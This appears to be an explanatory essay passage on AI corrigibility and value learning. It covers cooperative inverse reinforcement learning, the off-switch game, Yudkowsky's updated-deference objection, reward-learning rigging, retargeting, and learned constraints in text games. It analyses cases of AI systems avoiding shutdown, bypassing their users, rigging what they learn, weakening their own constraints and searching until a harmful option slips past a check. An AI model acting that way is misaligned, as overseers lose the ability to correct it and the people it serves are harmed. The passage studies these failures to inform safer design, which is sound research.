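Some writers want to make strategic restraint last by giving AIs more to lose. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib, a legal scholar, argues that AIs with rights to make contracts, hold property and sue would be less likely to attack humanity, because many small trades can be worth more to both sides than a damaging conflict. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett likewise expects AIs that don't share our values to seek legal rights and trade with us rather than overthrow our institutions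 by force.

This could matter a great deal while neither side can easily defeat the other, but only if an AI would lose more by taking what people have than by buying it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives reasons why that might stop being true. A single AI might dominate all its rivals, or several AIs might make agreements among themselves and enjoy the benefits of law and trade without extending them to us.

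Bostrom describes one way strategic motives could produce lasting restraint. An agent that lost valuable deals because its partners didn't trust it would have a reason to make keeping its commitments a final goal, and to let others verify the change. A controller that did this would keep its promises even after people lost the power to punish it. But it would have to make the change while people still had something to offer, and they would need a way to check its goals that a skilled deceiver couldn't fake.

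## Restraint that comes from uncertainty about what people want

Strategic restraint ends once people can no longer punish an AI for causing harm. Value learning can give the AI a different reason to hold back. If its objective is to satisfy a person and it is unsure what she wants, her objections are evidence that it is about to make a mistake. It would therefore accept correction even from someone who had no power to punish it. This is the best case from value learning for premise 4, the claim that a value concept can govern a system's choices.

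### A game with one reward function

If an AI adopted the reward function it inferred through ordinary IRL as its own, watching people make coffee every morning would leave it wanting coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead make the person and the AI partners in a game. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) works as follows:

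1. Chance sets the starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. Both players know how likely each θ is, but only the person sees the actual one.
2. At each step, both players see the state s and choose actions, aᴴ for the human and aᴿ for the AI.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), although the AI cannot observe how large it is.

The AI's objective never changes. It always tries to increase the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns about θ.

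Sharing a reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the AI then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. An AI that assumed she was working alone would learn only that she prefers paperclips. If it had started out treating every value of a paperclip between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it would estimate that value at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the AI concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

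### Why an uncertain AI lets people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to an AI that a person may want to switch off. The AI has a plan worth U to her, and switching it off is worth 0. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for her decision.

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the AI considers possible. If the AI waits and the person decides well, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Averaging preserves this, so

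E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a video service aims to benefit Mara and is considering turning on autoplay for a month. She might enjoy it (+10) or lose sleep (−8), and the service assigns each outcome a probability of 0.5. With these invented numbers, turning autoplay on has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, and leaving it off has a value of 0. Asking her first has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the service would then turn autoplay on only if she would enjoy it.

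Now suppose that Mara gives the wrong answer with probability q, whichever answer is right. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 10(1 − q) − 0.5 × 8q, or 5 − 9q. This beats acting at once only while q is below 4/9. In the original paper's example, a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone, because the toddler would err too often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for an AI whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and let C be the event that she overrules what the AI would otherwise have done. Waiting beats the next best option by

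σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

The first term is large when the AI is very uncertain and the person's approval rises steeply with the plan's value to her. The second term is the value that would be lost if she interfered at random. The AI's deference therefore depends on both its uncertainty and her ability to judge her own interests.

### Why a controller has no such reason to wait

A controller pursues an objective other than U. Suppose a second service would gain 6 points of viewing from autoplay, whether or not Mara was glad of it. Both services have the same information about her and expect her to say yes half the time.

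| Option | Score for a service that counts worth to Mara | Score for a service that counts viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Turn autoplay on | 1 | 6 |
| Ask Mara and do as she says | 5 | 3 |
| Leave it off | 0 | 0 |

For the controller, the expected value of asking is 6 times the probability that Mara says yes, so it can never exceed 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get the same result when they replace the person's decision with a random event unrelated to U. Waiting then leads at random to either acting or switching off, so its expected value can't exceed that of the better option. Mara's decision isn't random, but the controller learns nothing from it about how much viewing autoplay would bring.

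Suppose both services learn that Mara would certainly say no. The value learner estimates that autoplay is worth −8 to her and leaves it off. The controller uses the same evidence only to predict that asking her would block autoplay. It still scores autoplay at 6, but its score for asking falls from 3 to 0, so it has more reason to avoid asking. Improving a controller's model of people can therefore make it less likely to consult them.

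A controller might still ask Mara before turning on autoplay if her answer predicted its own results, but this restraint would only be strategic. For example, if unhappy viewers cancelled, autoplay might earn the controller 6 points if Mara liked it and lose 4 if she didn't. If both were equally likely, turning it on without asking would be worth 1 point on average, while asking first would be worth 3, because the controller could leave it off if she disliked it.

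*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result holds only if the AI is already trying to optimise a human's utility. Suppose the controller's builders gave a weight of w in its objective to what each option is worth to Mara. Turning autoplay on would score 6 + w and asking her would score 3 + 5w, so the controller would ask only if w were above 0.75. Uncertainty about what Mara wants can make a system that already values her interests more cautious, but it can't make a system start valuing them.

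### How deference fades

The value learner's reason to ask weakens as it becomes more confident. The table uses the same worths of +10 and −8.

| Chance that autoplay suits Mara | Turn it on | Ask, if she never errs | Ask, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.80 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

If Mara is never wrong, the advantage of asking shrinks from 4 points to 0.4, and a little lost time or annoyance could outweigh what remains. If she is wrong 10% of the time, the AI should stop asking once its confidence passes about 88%.

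An AI can stop deferring to people and still limit itself. If it knew that autoplay would make Mara sleep less, it would leave autoplay off without asking her. If its confidence is justified, she loses nothing when it stops consulting her.

But the AI's confidence may come from a bad model of Mara. If it assumed she was only noisily rational, it would watch her choose the next episode night after night and conclude that autoplay suited her. It would then treat her objection as a mistake. Wrong assumptions about human error can therefore both mislead IRL and remove the AI's reason to listen when she tries to correct it.

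Designers can't avoid this just by making the AI less confident. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

A strong initial belief can prevent correction even when the AI understands how the person acts. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the only good next move for the shape she wants is a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. If she places one at the side, the robot should consider that move twice as likely under her actual goal. If it initially gave that goal probability b, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b).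 A starting probability of 0.3 rises only to 0.46, so the robot still completes the wrong shape. Placing a block on top would strengthen its mistaken belief. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal, she cannot stop it in time.

Lazarski and Fisac have the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so when she places one at the side, the robot can infer which shape she wants. They prove that this resolves the confusion in a single step for a limited class of tasks, and they tested it only on block-building. Critics of such methods worry that a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach it.

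Programming errors can be worse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. When θ is 1, the faulty AI scores the risky action at +54, but the action is really worth −50. This combination occurs 5% of the time and takes 2.5 points off the average result, more than all the other cases together can add.

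Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI rates continuing much higher than stopping. It may have learned θ perfectly from the person and still get the sign of her interests wrong. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this AI, since the proof assumes its beliefs about U are correct.

If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which gives her an average result of 0.9. But a faulty AI will avoid reaching the point where the command applies if it can. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately verified module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise uses separate utilities to guarantee obedience and doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about preferences.

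### Learning what people want and then ignoring them

Yudkowsky raised a more general objection in an essay on what he calls the problem of *updated deference*. An AI that is unsure what people want may do better by studying them until it knows, and then pursuing what it learned they want without their interference.

As a made-up example, suppose an AI has three equally likely theories of what people want. It can make a plan worth 10 under one theory and nothing under the others. If people switch it off and do the work themselves, the result will be worth 6 whichever theory is true.

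| Option | Expected score by the AI's own theories |
|---|---|
| Pick a theory and act on it | 3.3 |
| Let people switch it off | 6 |
| Avoid being switched off, learn which theory is true, then act | Nearly 10 |

The case for deference is based on comparing the first two rows. Yudkowsky adds the third, which the AI can prefer before it has finished learning. If it can foresee that it will eventually know what to do, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

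Convincing the AI that it can't learn from people doesn't make it defer to them. It would defer only if it thought that their choices were a good guide to its true objective, and in that case it could learn from watching them.

The outcome for people depends on whether one of the three theories is right. If one is, people get nearly 10 instead of 6, and few would object. If all three are that people want the universe filled with paperclips, differing only on the colour, people get nothing and can no longer switch the AI off.

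Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL and off-switch papers, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports his replies:

- An AI could become certain of terrible values only if its designers had given every better alternative a probability of zero at the start. With a broad prior, it would keep acting cautiously, asking permission and observing.
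- If the AI's extra option is to keep observing, that does no harm when observation is guaranteed to be harmless. When it isn't, the AI has a reason to ask about that too.
- If the learned values were wrong by only 0.1%, in the sense that people got 99.9% of the achievable benefit, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before the AI is certain. It then maximises the average of the remaining theories, and he expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone can currently write down. He agreed that an AI with a perfect rule would do what people wanted, but argued that if the builders had left out one line of code, the AI would not let them add it later.

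Russell is right that a broad prior protects against some of these failures. But giving the true values some probability isn't enough, because behaviour alone can't distinguish them from their reverse. The designers have to supply normative assumptions that can. Russell's case is therefore much stronger for an AI that starts with good assumptions about how people err, and for one that can also learn from what people say about their mistakes.

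### When the AI knows something the person does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

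| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. These choices give an overall average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 7/4. So even an AI that shares the user's objective and trusts her judgement can have a reason to bypass her.

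If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could choose correctly every time, and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best policy less deferential.

*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a CIRL agent is guaranteed to respect shutdown. Two of these are that the agent knows what the person has observed and that she never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. More capable AIs will often know things that their users don't, and *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) objects that CIRL leaves this out. It proposes a model in which the person has private knowledge of her preferences and the AI has private knowledge of how good its proposal is.

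### Steering what it learns

An AI that learns its objective while acting on it may also be able to influence what it learns. For example, a service could word its survey so that Mara's answers gave it an easier objective, even if her tastes stayed the same. This differs from changing what someone wants, as in Bob's conversion.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1, because banking is the easier goal to satisfy. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker", that the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother loses 1 point. The child asks her anyway and ends up with 9 points instead of 1. But asking her is the worse choice under either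 goal, because the child always loses a point and gets no better at anything.

The researchers then trained agents in a small grid where money, a stethoscope and the two parents were in different squares. Each step lowered the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that hadn't asked either parent gave the two goals equal weight when scoring its actions. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

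| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Its own score | Score by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", as the agent knows | Visit the mother for an answer it already knows, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor", as the agent knows | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Unknown, and the parents may disagree | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 |

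In the second row, the agent can predict people's answer perfectly but gains by never hearing it. Knowing what they would say doesn't restrain the agent, because its objective changes only when they actually answer.

Armstrong and colleagues give two conditions for avoiding such behaviour. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions don't change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible answers. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world that the agent can't control determine the reward function, so the agent can only discover it.

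Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still exploit some unriggable processes. Imagine that a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and that it is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Either way, white's victory is the goal half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

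One way to make a process uninfluenceable is to define the objective by what would have happened without the agent. An AI told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now could write the reward itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if its objective were instead the reward the person would have written had the AI never been turned on.

CIRL also meets the condition if its model of the person is right, because θ is fixed before the game begins. If Mara would say yes to a leading question whatever she wanted, the AI would learn nothing from her yes. The danger returns if a system treats her answer as the definition of its objective, or if people can rewrite the learning process while the system runs. Armstrong and colleagues say such rewriting almost certainly makes the process riggable. Builders who want to correct mistakes later therefore have to give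 up some of this protection.

### Assistants that calculate when to ask

CIRL games are too demanding to solve exactly for most practical tasks, but researchers have made progress with approximations. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for such games. AssistanceZero helped users in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

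Language models pose a further difficulty. The designer of a CIRL system writes down a prior over what people want and a rule for updating it, but training a neural network offers no obvious place to put either. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, avoid this by running an explicit procedure around the model:

1. The model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
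2. It simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each interpretation.
3. It estimates how much better its next action would be after hearing the answer.
4. It asks only if this makes asking, after its costs, worth more than acting at once.

On simulated household tasks, the procedure satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acted first, as it should according to the theory. Language models simulated all the users, so real people's answers might be less helpful.

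Without this procedure, ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as the researchers increased their reasoning effort. More reasoning did not make them better at recognising when to consult the user, so builders can't assume that more capable assistants will defer at the right moments unless they design them to.

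## Ways to make a learned value concept limit the system's choices

Unlike an assistant built to satisfy its user, a controller trained to keep people watching gives their interests no weight, however well it understands them. If it has formed a concept of their values, its builders could make that concept its new aim, or they could keep its current aim and use the concept to rule out some of its options.

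### Giving the system a new aim

Wentworth proposed a direct way to replace a system's aim in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumes that the system has a suitable concept, and that it contains a general-purpose search process that can take any goal and look for plans to achieve it. The builders would then proceed as follows:

1. Find the internal concept that matches their chosen target, such as human values or the user's intentions.
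2. Find the search process.
3. Make the concept the goal of the search, by rewiring the network or setting the search's input.

With this method, called *retargeting*, the builders would set the goal themselves instead of hoping that training had instilled it, but they would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth expects they would have to build the target from several of the system's concepts, and repeat the procedure during training so that a badly aimed system never gets far. He guesses that a user's intentions would be easier to express in the system's terms than human values would be. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Retargeting was still his goal at the end of 2025, according to his annual update, *The Plan* (2025).

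Steven Byrnes makes a similar proposal for AIs that learn the way he thinks human brains do. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, one part of the system generates thoughts and another gives each thought a *valence*, a score for how appealing it is. A thought's valence is roughly a weighted average of its concepts' valences. Someone who falls in love with the moon will want moon-themed trading cards and hate the idea of a villain blowing up the moon, because the moon is part of both thoughts. Builders could find the activity that represents "human flourishing" in the AI, give it a very high valence and set all other valences to zero.

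To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the video service's thought of showing Mara the series is half "she keeps watching" and half "she flourishes less". If the service gives these parts valences of 1 and 0, the thought scores 0.5. If the builders change the valences to 0 and −10, the thought scores −5, and the service no longer favors showing her the series.

Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and lists ways it could fail. An AI that valued only human flourishing might neglect to charge its battery, so he suggests letting the old valences fade gradually while useful habits gain value by contributing to flourishing. The AI might then come to value those habits for their own sake. The builders might also pick the wrong concept: if they looked for activity that occurs when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they might find the concept of a person saying those words.

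Seth Herd treats these plans as versions of one strategy, in which a system learns many concepts by any method and its builders then select its goal from among them. He compares it to teaching an alien about kindness. From examples alone, the alien might learn something related but importantly different. If we could read its mind, we could wait until it was thinking about kindness and signal that this was what we meant. With an agent built around a language model, the builders can state the goal in words.

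Designers would still have to choose which concept to use. The philosopher Michael Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, proposes the love of humanity. He means the love between close friends or family and compassion for people in need. The AI would start with a rough idea of love and keep refining it as it became more capable. According to research Prinzing cites, people in different cultures agree fairly well about what love involves, including trust, honesty and respect. They also find it contradictory to say that someone loves a person but doesn't care about her well-being for her own sake.

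Prinzing argues that love inherently limits how we treat the people we love. Someone who killed a healthy man to save five others with his organs could hardly claim to have loved him. A service that loved Mara would therefore want her to do well without treating her as a quantity to maximise, and would care that she runs her own life. It could also study real loving relationships, whereas nobody has an example of what humanity would want under ideal conditions.

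The proposal assumes that builders already know how to get an AI to learn concepts like love, which may be hard for a mind so unlike ours. Letting the AI refine the concept helps only if it starts from roughly the right one. If the service took love to mean something closer to Mara's approval, further study would make it better at winning her approval.

### Whether there is a search process to retarget

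The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that the systems we care about will contain a search process of the kind Wentworth describes. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argues that search is inefficient compared with *heuristics*, or learned shortcuts. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and the result then depends mostly on how it came up with those plans. If the service's shortcuts only ever suggest cliffhangers, asking it to pick the best suggestion for Mara won't help her much.

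Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a square is a useful guide whichever square you want to reach. He also expects a general system to break problems into smaller ones and use the same search process on each. Builders would need to change only the outermost goal, since the smaller goals would follow from it. Shah agrees that a trained system could plausibly work like this, but still expects systems to depend mostly on skills tuned to their training tasks.

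Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to argue that retargeting would make a system much less capable. Stockfish searches through possible moves using specialised estimates of which positions lead to a win. Most of these estimates would be useless if its goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Similarly, a video service suddenly retargeted at Mara's welfare would have been trained for years to predict clicks, with little training in predicting how an evening's viewing would affect her month. It might try to help her but do it badly, and lose customers to services that still aimed for clicks.

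Small networks provide some evidence on both sides. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers looked at 128 channels partway through the network and found 11 that tracked the cheese. Changing one activation out of 32,768 often sent the network to a place they had chosen.

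The edits gave only partial control. Averaged over possible targets in small mazes, the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the target was 0.647 with one edit and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it. The edits also didn't remove the network's attraction to the corner. More importantly for retargeting, they changed where the network located the cheese but not the network's goal. The equivalent for the video service would be to make it wrongly predict that the film would hold Mara's attention best.

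The puzzle game Sokoban, in which players push boxes onto target squares, offers better evidence of search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found signs of this in a network designed without a planning procedure. The network represented routes before taking them, and seemed to evaluate and revise them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced the planning process in a Sokoban network and found that the network's preference for short routes was built into that process. These findings support Wentworth's expectation that training can produce search, but also Shah's suspicion that the goal might not be a separate part that builders can replace.

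Language models seem easier to redirect for a short time. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) asked a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs with several sub-tasks. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information between words) whose outputs encoded the next sub-task before the model began writing it. When they copied this encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same sub-task in C++ up to 96% of the time.

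But the model didn't appear to store its goal anywhere for long. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps re-reading the task in the prompt and comparing it with what it has written so far. If so, builders would have to keep intervening, or change the instructions, to give such a model a new aim. That favours Herd's version for language model agents, but anyone else who can change the instructions can change the aim too. Reasoning is a further complication, because in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) it shifted an agent's internal representations away from the positions of the agent and the goal, and towards the agent's next action.

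One critic of *The Plan* goes further than Shah, expecting an AI's values to be spread so messily through its mind that giving it a precise new set might be as hard as writing a new mind. Another commenter replied that people can easily work out what they would do if they had different goals, and that these plans are not much worse than the ones they make for their own goals. The critic then became somewhat more hopeful about retargeting a mind to well-defined research problems, if a perhaps tenfold loss in effectiveness were acceptable. Human values are a harder target because they have to guide the system through situations that nobody has foreseen.

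### Keeping the old aim under a constraint

A constraint doesn't require builders to find or replace the system's goal. They need a way to check its options before it acts. In symbols, the system chooses the option a that

maximises V(a), subject to Ŵ(a) ≥ W₀.

V(a) is how well the option serves the system's own objective, Ŵ(a) is the value concept's estimate of how well off the person would be, and W₀ is a baseline, here what Mara would get if the service offered nothing. Choosing a baseline is harder when a system can change what people want. Suppose the service can also offer her a harmless, fairly engaging quiz show.

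| Option | Chance that Mara keeps watching, V | Worth to Mara, W |
|---|---|---|
| Cliffhanger series | 0.8 | −2 |
| Quiz show | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| Film | 0.5 | +3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the service picks the series. If its builders replace its aim with Mara's welfare, it picks the film. If they keep its aim but add the constraint, it picks the quiz, the most engaging option that leaves her no worse off. The constraint protects her from the series but gives her little of the benefit the service could provide. This is close to Carlsmith's modest aim of an AI that rejects certain actions without sharing all our goals.

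The builders could instead add Mara's welfare to the service's score with a fixed weight, but a large enough gain in viewing would then outweigh harm to her. The constraint rules out any choice that violates it, however large the gain, so it better suits a controller whose incentives may change.

A constraint that applies only to Mara's average welfare, rather than to each evening, would still let the service harm her on some evenings. If the service had to keep her average at or above zero, it could show her the quiz on four evenings out of five and the series on the fifth. Her average would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, and the chance that she kept watching would rise from 0.70 to 0.72. An average over all viewers would have the same flaw, since the service could harm Mara as long as other people gained enough.

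*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) recommends training language model agents to treat ethical, legal and safety requirements as limits on which strategies they may consider, instead of as penalties to weigh against success. In its tests, agents that had to meet a performance target and found no honest way to do so sometimes acted unethically, and later correctly identified their own actions as unethical. Some did this even when nobody had told them to meet the target at any cost.

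Most research that uses reinforcement learning to align AI with human values already has an agent pursue an ordinary reward under ethical constraints, according to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026). The paper objects to calling such agents moral. For example, it describes a Pac-Man player that combines a policy of sparing ghosts with one of collecting points. How often the player spares ghosts depends on a setting its designers choose. The objection to the label is fair, but self-limitation requires only that a value concept count against options the player would otherwise take.

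### Artificial consciences in text games

Researchers first tested such constraints at scale in text adventures. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 Infocom games, mostly from the 1980s. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code and marking actions that helped or harmed someone. The agents earned reward only for progress in the games.

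Each agent learned a number Q(c, a) for how much reward to expect from action a in context c. The researchers added an *artificial conscience*, a language model trained on everyday moral judgements that gave each action an immorality score f(a). The agent then chose using

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ],

where the last factor is 1 if the score exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. They set γ to 10, which was large enough to work as a ban on any action the conscience rejected. For comparison, they also tried a penalty of 0.5 in the reward, and a perfect conscience that could see the annotators' marks.

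| Agent | Harm to others per session | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned conscience, penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Learned conscience, ban | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect conscience, penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Perfect conscience, ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The learned conscience with a ban reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The perfect conscience reduced it by 96%, so the agents' restraint depended mainly on how well the conscience detected harm. With either conscience, the ban worked better than the penalty, although a larger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

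The learned conscience got only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions right, and it judged each action from a short sentence describing it, with no information about the surroundings. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced it with a model that estimated how pleasant a situation was, the agents did more harm overall but less of the most serious kind, which fell from 0.054 to 0.040 per session. A welfare estimate like Ŵ may catch some grave harms that a model of moral rules misses.

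These agents probably seldom had to choose between making progress and acting morally, because they completed less than 4% of a game on average, though they got further in a few. Experts who finished the games scored 14.12 for harm, and 17% of their rewarded actions were immoral. The later MACHIAVELLI games test this conflict better because trained agents get further in them. In ten of these games, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* compared a conscience that influences an agent throughout training with classifiers that adjust the choices of an agent already trained to score points.

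| Agent | Share of available points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for points | 29.7% | 162 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7% | 106 |
| Classifiers have half the say | 15.6% | 100 |
| Classifiers have the whole say | 11.9% | 95 |
| Random play | 12.0% | 100 |

The conscience used in training removed most of the extra violations and lowered the agent's score by only 2 percentage points. The classifiers removed slightly more violations but also much of the agent's skill, and when they fully controlled its choices, it scored no better than random play. Each classifier targeted one kind of violation and was more effective against that kind, with killing, for example, falling from 162 to 50. This suggests training a controller with the constraint in place, so that it learns to succeed within it.

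Runs with less killing and physical harm also tended to have more deception and spying, probably because the games often offered these as alternatives. A service forbidden to make Mara lose sleep might similarly start misleading her about how long a programme lasts. Steering the agents with a trained-in conscience in the opposite direction brought deception and killing back close to their original levels, so the protection depends on who controls the steering.

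Research on other methods supports the same conclusion. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) reports that language model agents in MACHIAVELLI behaved better in almost every respect when instructed to act ethically, although they became slightly more deceptive. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* describes a system that learns an individual's values from a small amount of feedback, which is closer to what a service would need to protect Mara in particular. Value directions in current language models offer another way to influence choices from inside the model.

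All these consciences came from human text or human judgements. A concept that a controller had formed for itself would have one advantage over them, because it could draw on everything the controller knew about the consequences of an option. If a conscience's only input is "I show Mara a series", its judgement can't take into account that she has an exam in the morning.

### Concepts that fail or drift

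A value concept that is accurate enough for prediction may not be accurate enough to limit the system's choices. Suppose the service learned about Mara's welfare from evenings when she watched films and series. It then invents a companion character that sends her messages all day. The service may classify this as friendship because friendly messages usually went with good evenings in the past. An error that would have slightly reduced her viewing when the concept was used only for prediction could, once the concept is a constraint, allow the service to launch the character.

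Learning can also split a concept. Byrnes expects an AI to find that the things it associates with human flourishing no longer occur together in a changed world. He doesn't know what it would do then, but he hopes it would settle on something good. For example, Mara's health, company and satisfaction usually occur together, but the companion character might make her more satisfied while leaving her with fewer friends. The service would have to decide which of these its concept was about, and its builders would have no control over the decision.

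If the builders keep rewarding the service for viewing, further training could corrupt the concept. Any change that makes the concept rate the series more highly will let the service show it and earn reward, so training could gradually make the concept give high ratings to whatever holds Mara's attention. The builders could keep a frozen copy of the concept, but the copy might misinterpret the network's activations once further training has changed them. They could also retrain the copy regularly, but people would have to keep supplying new judgements.

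A system that can modify itself raises a similar problem. Byrnes argues that an AI that valued human flourishing would not trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, because, like the AI that wanted titanium cubes, it would judge the plan by its current values. That protection disappears when the service still aims to increase viewing and the learned concept only supplies a constraint. Weakening the constraint would then increase the service's score, so the service would have reason to do it unless the constraint itself ruled this out by correctly predicting that people would suffer as a result.

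### Searching until a harmful option passes

Even a stable and fairly accurate check can fail if the system considers enough options. Suppose the check wrongly passes 1% of harmful options, and the service considers 1,000 of them. On average, ten will pass. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If harmful options hold attention best, the service will therefore almost always choose one.

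In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, the classifiers detected 89.6% of unethical actions on average, so they missed 10.4%. The table compares that with a miss rate of 1%.

| Harmful options considered | Chance that at least one passes if the check misses 1% | Chance if it misses 10.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 67% |
| 100 | 63% | Above 99.99% |
| 1,000 | Above 99.99% | Practically certain |

To keep the chance of a failure below 1% when a system considers 1,000 harmful options, the check could miss no more than about one in 100,000.

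In practice, the check's errors are not independent. If all 1,000 options were variations on one series, the check might reject them all or pass them all, and the chance of a failure could be as low as 1%. But a shared blind spot would let the service use the same kind of harm repeatedly. A service that learned from experience which offers passed the check would also begin to seek out errors instead of finding them by chance.

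The damage the errors do depends on the system's aim. Take again a value concept whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 1,000 harmful options worth −2 each to Mara. Suppose all of them are more engaging than the film, which is worth +3.

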